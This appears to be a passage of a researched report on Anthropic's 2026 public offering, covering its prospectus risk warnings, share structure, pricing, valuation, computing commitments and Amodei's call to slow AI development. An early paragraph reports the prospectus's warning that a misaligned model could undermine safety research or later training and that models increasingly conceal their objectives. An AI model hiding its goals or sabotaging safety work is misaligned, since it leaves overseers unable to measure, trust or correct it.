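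These resemble the kinds of isolation that journalists had described in July. Anthropic told investors that if a government excluded it, commercial customers and partners could do the same. It also discussed the trouble that Fable's data retention rule had caused, as Mowshowitz noted.

Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and wrote that people inside the company share this concern. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or weaken the training of later models. Anthropic added that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also doubted whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI accident.

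Nolan called the prospectus's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public. Mowshowitz, who is more worried about AI than most investors, thought Anthropic had played down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because the warnings may be extreme for a software company's prospectus but mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. Amodei, for example, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

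Anthropic told buyers on the first page of the prospectus that it has a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". The founders' special share carries a majority of the general vote, so Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt such companies from some requirements for independent directors. Anthropic also created a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by business partners, so a chip supplier that disagrees with Anthropic's policies can own billions of dollars' worth of these shares without having a say in those policies.

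### How much weight the warnings deserve

A company that sells shares has a strong legal reason to mention every serious risk it can think of. Buyers may sue over an omitted risk if the share price later falls, but nobody can sue because a predicted disaster failed to happen. Lawyers therefore write long lists of risks, and Anthropic's took up about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages.

Warnings about governments are common too. The News International noted that SpaceX called strong relations with US agencies crucial in its own prospectus and warned that it could lose customers if those relations became strained. Most newly listed companies disclose dozens of risks that could ruin them, without predicting that they will happen. Anthropic's statement that customers "could" leave is likewise a risk warning rather than a forecast, and it gives no probability.

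The facts in a prospectus are better evidence than the warnings. A company risks serious legal trouble if it misstates the share of its revenue that comes from government agencies, so the figure of less than 1% is fairly reliable. Companies can also get into trouble for describing something as a possibility after it has happened. If Anthropic had known by October that a large group of customers had left over its disputes, its lawyers would have had good reason to report the loss as a fact. Smaller losses need not appear in the prospectus, and court records already show that one partner moved some of its work to a competitor.

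A prospectus also protects one group of readers, investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic had written at such length about the risks to shareholders but said little about the risks to everyone else. He proposed that AI companies publish a second document on the risks to the public. His complaint is fair, though the law on share sales did not require Anthropic to publish such a document.

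### From the draft to the first day of trading

The confidential draft of June 1 gave Anthropic the option to sell shares after the Securities and Exchange Commission finished its review. Details reached the press almost four months later. On September 29, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reported that the company had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025. The warning about governments followed on October 2, and the preliminary third-quarter revenue on October 14.

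Anthropic (2026) filed the prospectus publicly on October 26, without a price. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must file publicly at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings where it presents itself to investors. Anthropic then added its third-quarter results and opened its roadshow on November 10, 15 days after the filing. Buyers therefore knew about the slower growth and the operating loss before they ordered any shares.

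Anthropic (2026) first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, noted that even the top of the range was well short of the $2 trillion some people had suggested weeks earlier. Investors were selling AI stocks generally at the time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that the valuation being discussed fell from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion and then to about $1 trillion, before Anthropic settled on a range that started at $1.26 trillion. He also reported that banks had received different terms the night before, and that the final offering was slightly smaller and cheaper.

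The general fall in AI stocks and the weaker third quarter are enough to explain that decline, though some of it could reflect doubts about Amodei, whom several investors had criticized in private. The price recovered once orders came in. Anthropic sold more shares than it had first offered, at a price above the range. Stan reported that the shares rose on their first day while US stock indexes were at seven-month lows.

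Published valuations differ because they use different share counts. AP's valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) uses the higher closing price of $97, so its lower total implies about 13.4 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that employees and others may receive later. By that count, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close.

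The sale closed on November 20. By then, the banks that managed it had used their full option on extra shares, before the December deadline, so nothing about the offering was left to settle in early December. Anthropic (2026) put the total raised from the public at $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest.

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. These were the non-voting shares for business partners. At least three of the seven companies had signed the open-weights letter.

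The purchase shows that these companies expected to profit from Anthropic's growth. Most of them make chips or other parts for data centers, and some of the money they invested will come back to them as orders. Their investment is weaker evidence of trust than the same sum from a pension fund, because a supplier may gain from Anthropic's spending even if the shares do badly.

### Spending commitments

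Anthropic's announced commitments to buy computing came to more than $180 billion, according to AllMind. Accounts of the draft prospectus in September put the total at $518 billion over ten years. About 80% of that could not be cancelled, according to 赵. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in the October version, and Rijo reported $895.4 billion in the November amendment. These totals may not all cover the same items, but Anthropic was clearly still signing large contracts during the autumn.

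According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand in October and had spent very little of what it had raised. The share sale would add about $118 billion, for a total of nearly $250 billion, or a little over a quarter of the commitments. The rest would have to come from customers or new investors.

This makes lost business more dangerous for Anthropic than for a company with fewer fixed bills. At the third-quarter pace, it takes in $68 billion a year. If the $895 billion fell due evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, mostly for computing and infrastructure, before paying any staff. Its revenue therefore has to keep growing quickly for years, even through a quarrel with customers or officials.

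### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei's essay in favor of slowing AI development came out weeks before the public filing. PBS News put his warning about the danger to humanity in the headline of its report on the share sale. This was an unusual message from a chief executive about to ask the public for tens of billions of dollars to develop AI models.

Anthropic says in the prospectus that it will not slow down alone. Mowshowitz read the company as willing to let outside evaluators work inside it, while making the rest of the "Pacing the Frontier" program depend on the whole industry. He also concluded that its main business plan is to have AI systems improve AI systems, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Amodei was asking for limits on this research, which his company told investors it needed to survive.

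The two positions are consistent, since a lab can want a slowdown that applies to everyone and still compete as hard as possible until there is one. An investor could accept the essay calmly because the leading labs were unlikely to all agree to a slowdown soon, and until they did, calling for one carried little disadvantage.

Publishing the essay in the weeks before a share sale still carried some risk, and Amodei could have waited until December. Judging by the price buyers paid, it did not deter many of them. The decision to publish fits the impression of some investors, who said he rarely took their advice.

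An actual slowdown could hurt shareholders. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, and many businesses have barely begun to use them, so revenue might keep rising for some time. But if an agreement held revenue at $68 billion a year, the same even schedule of payments would leave Anthropic about $22 billion short every year before salaries. Amodei was therefore asking for a policy that could badly hurt his own company, while signing contracts that gave it a growing financial reason to hope the policy would come late.
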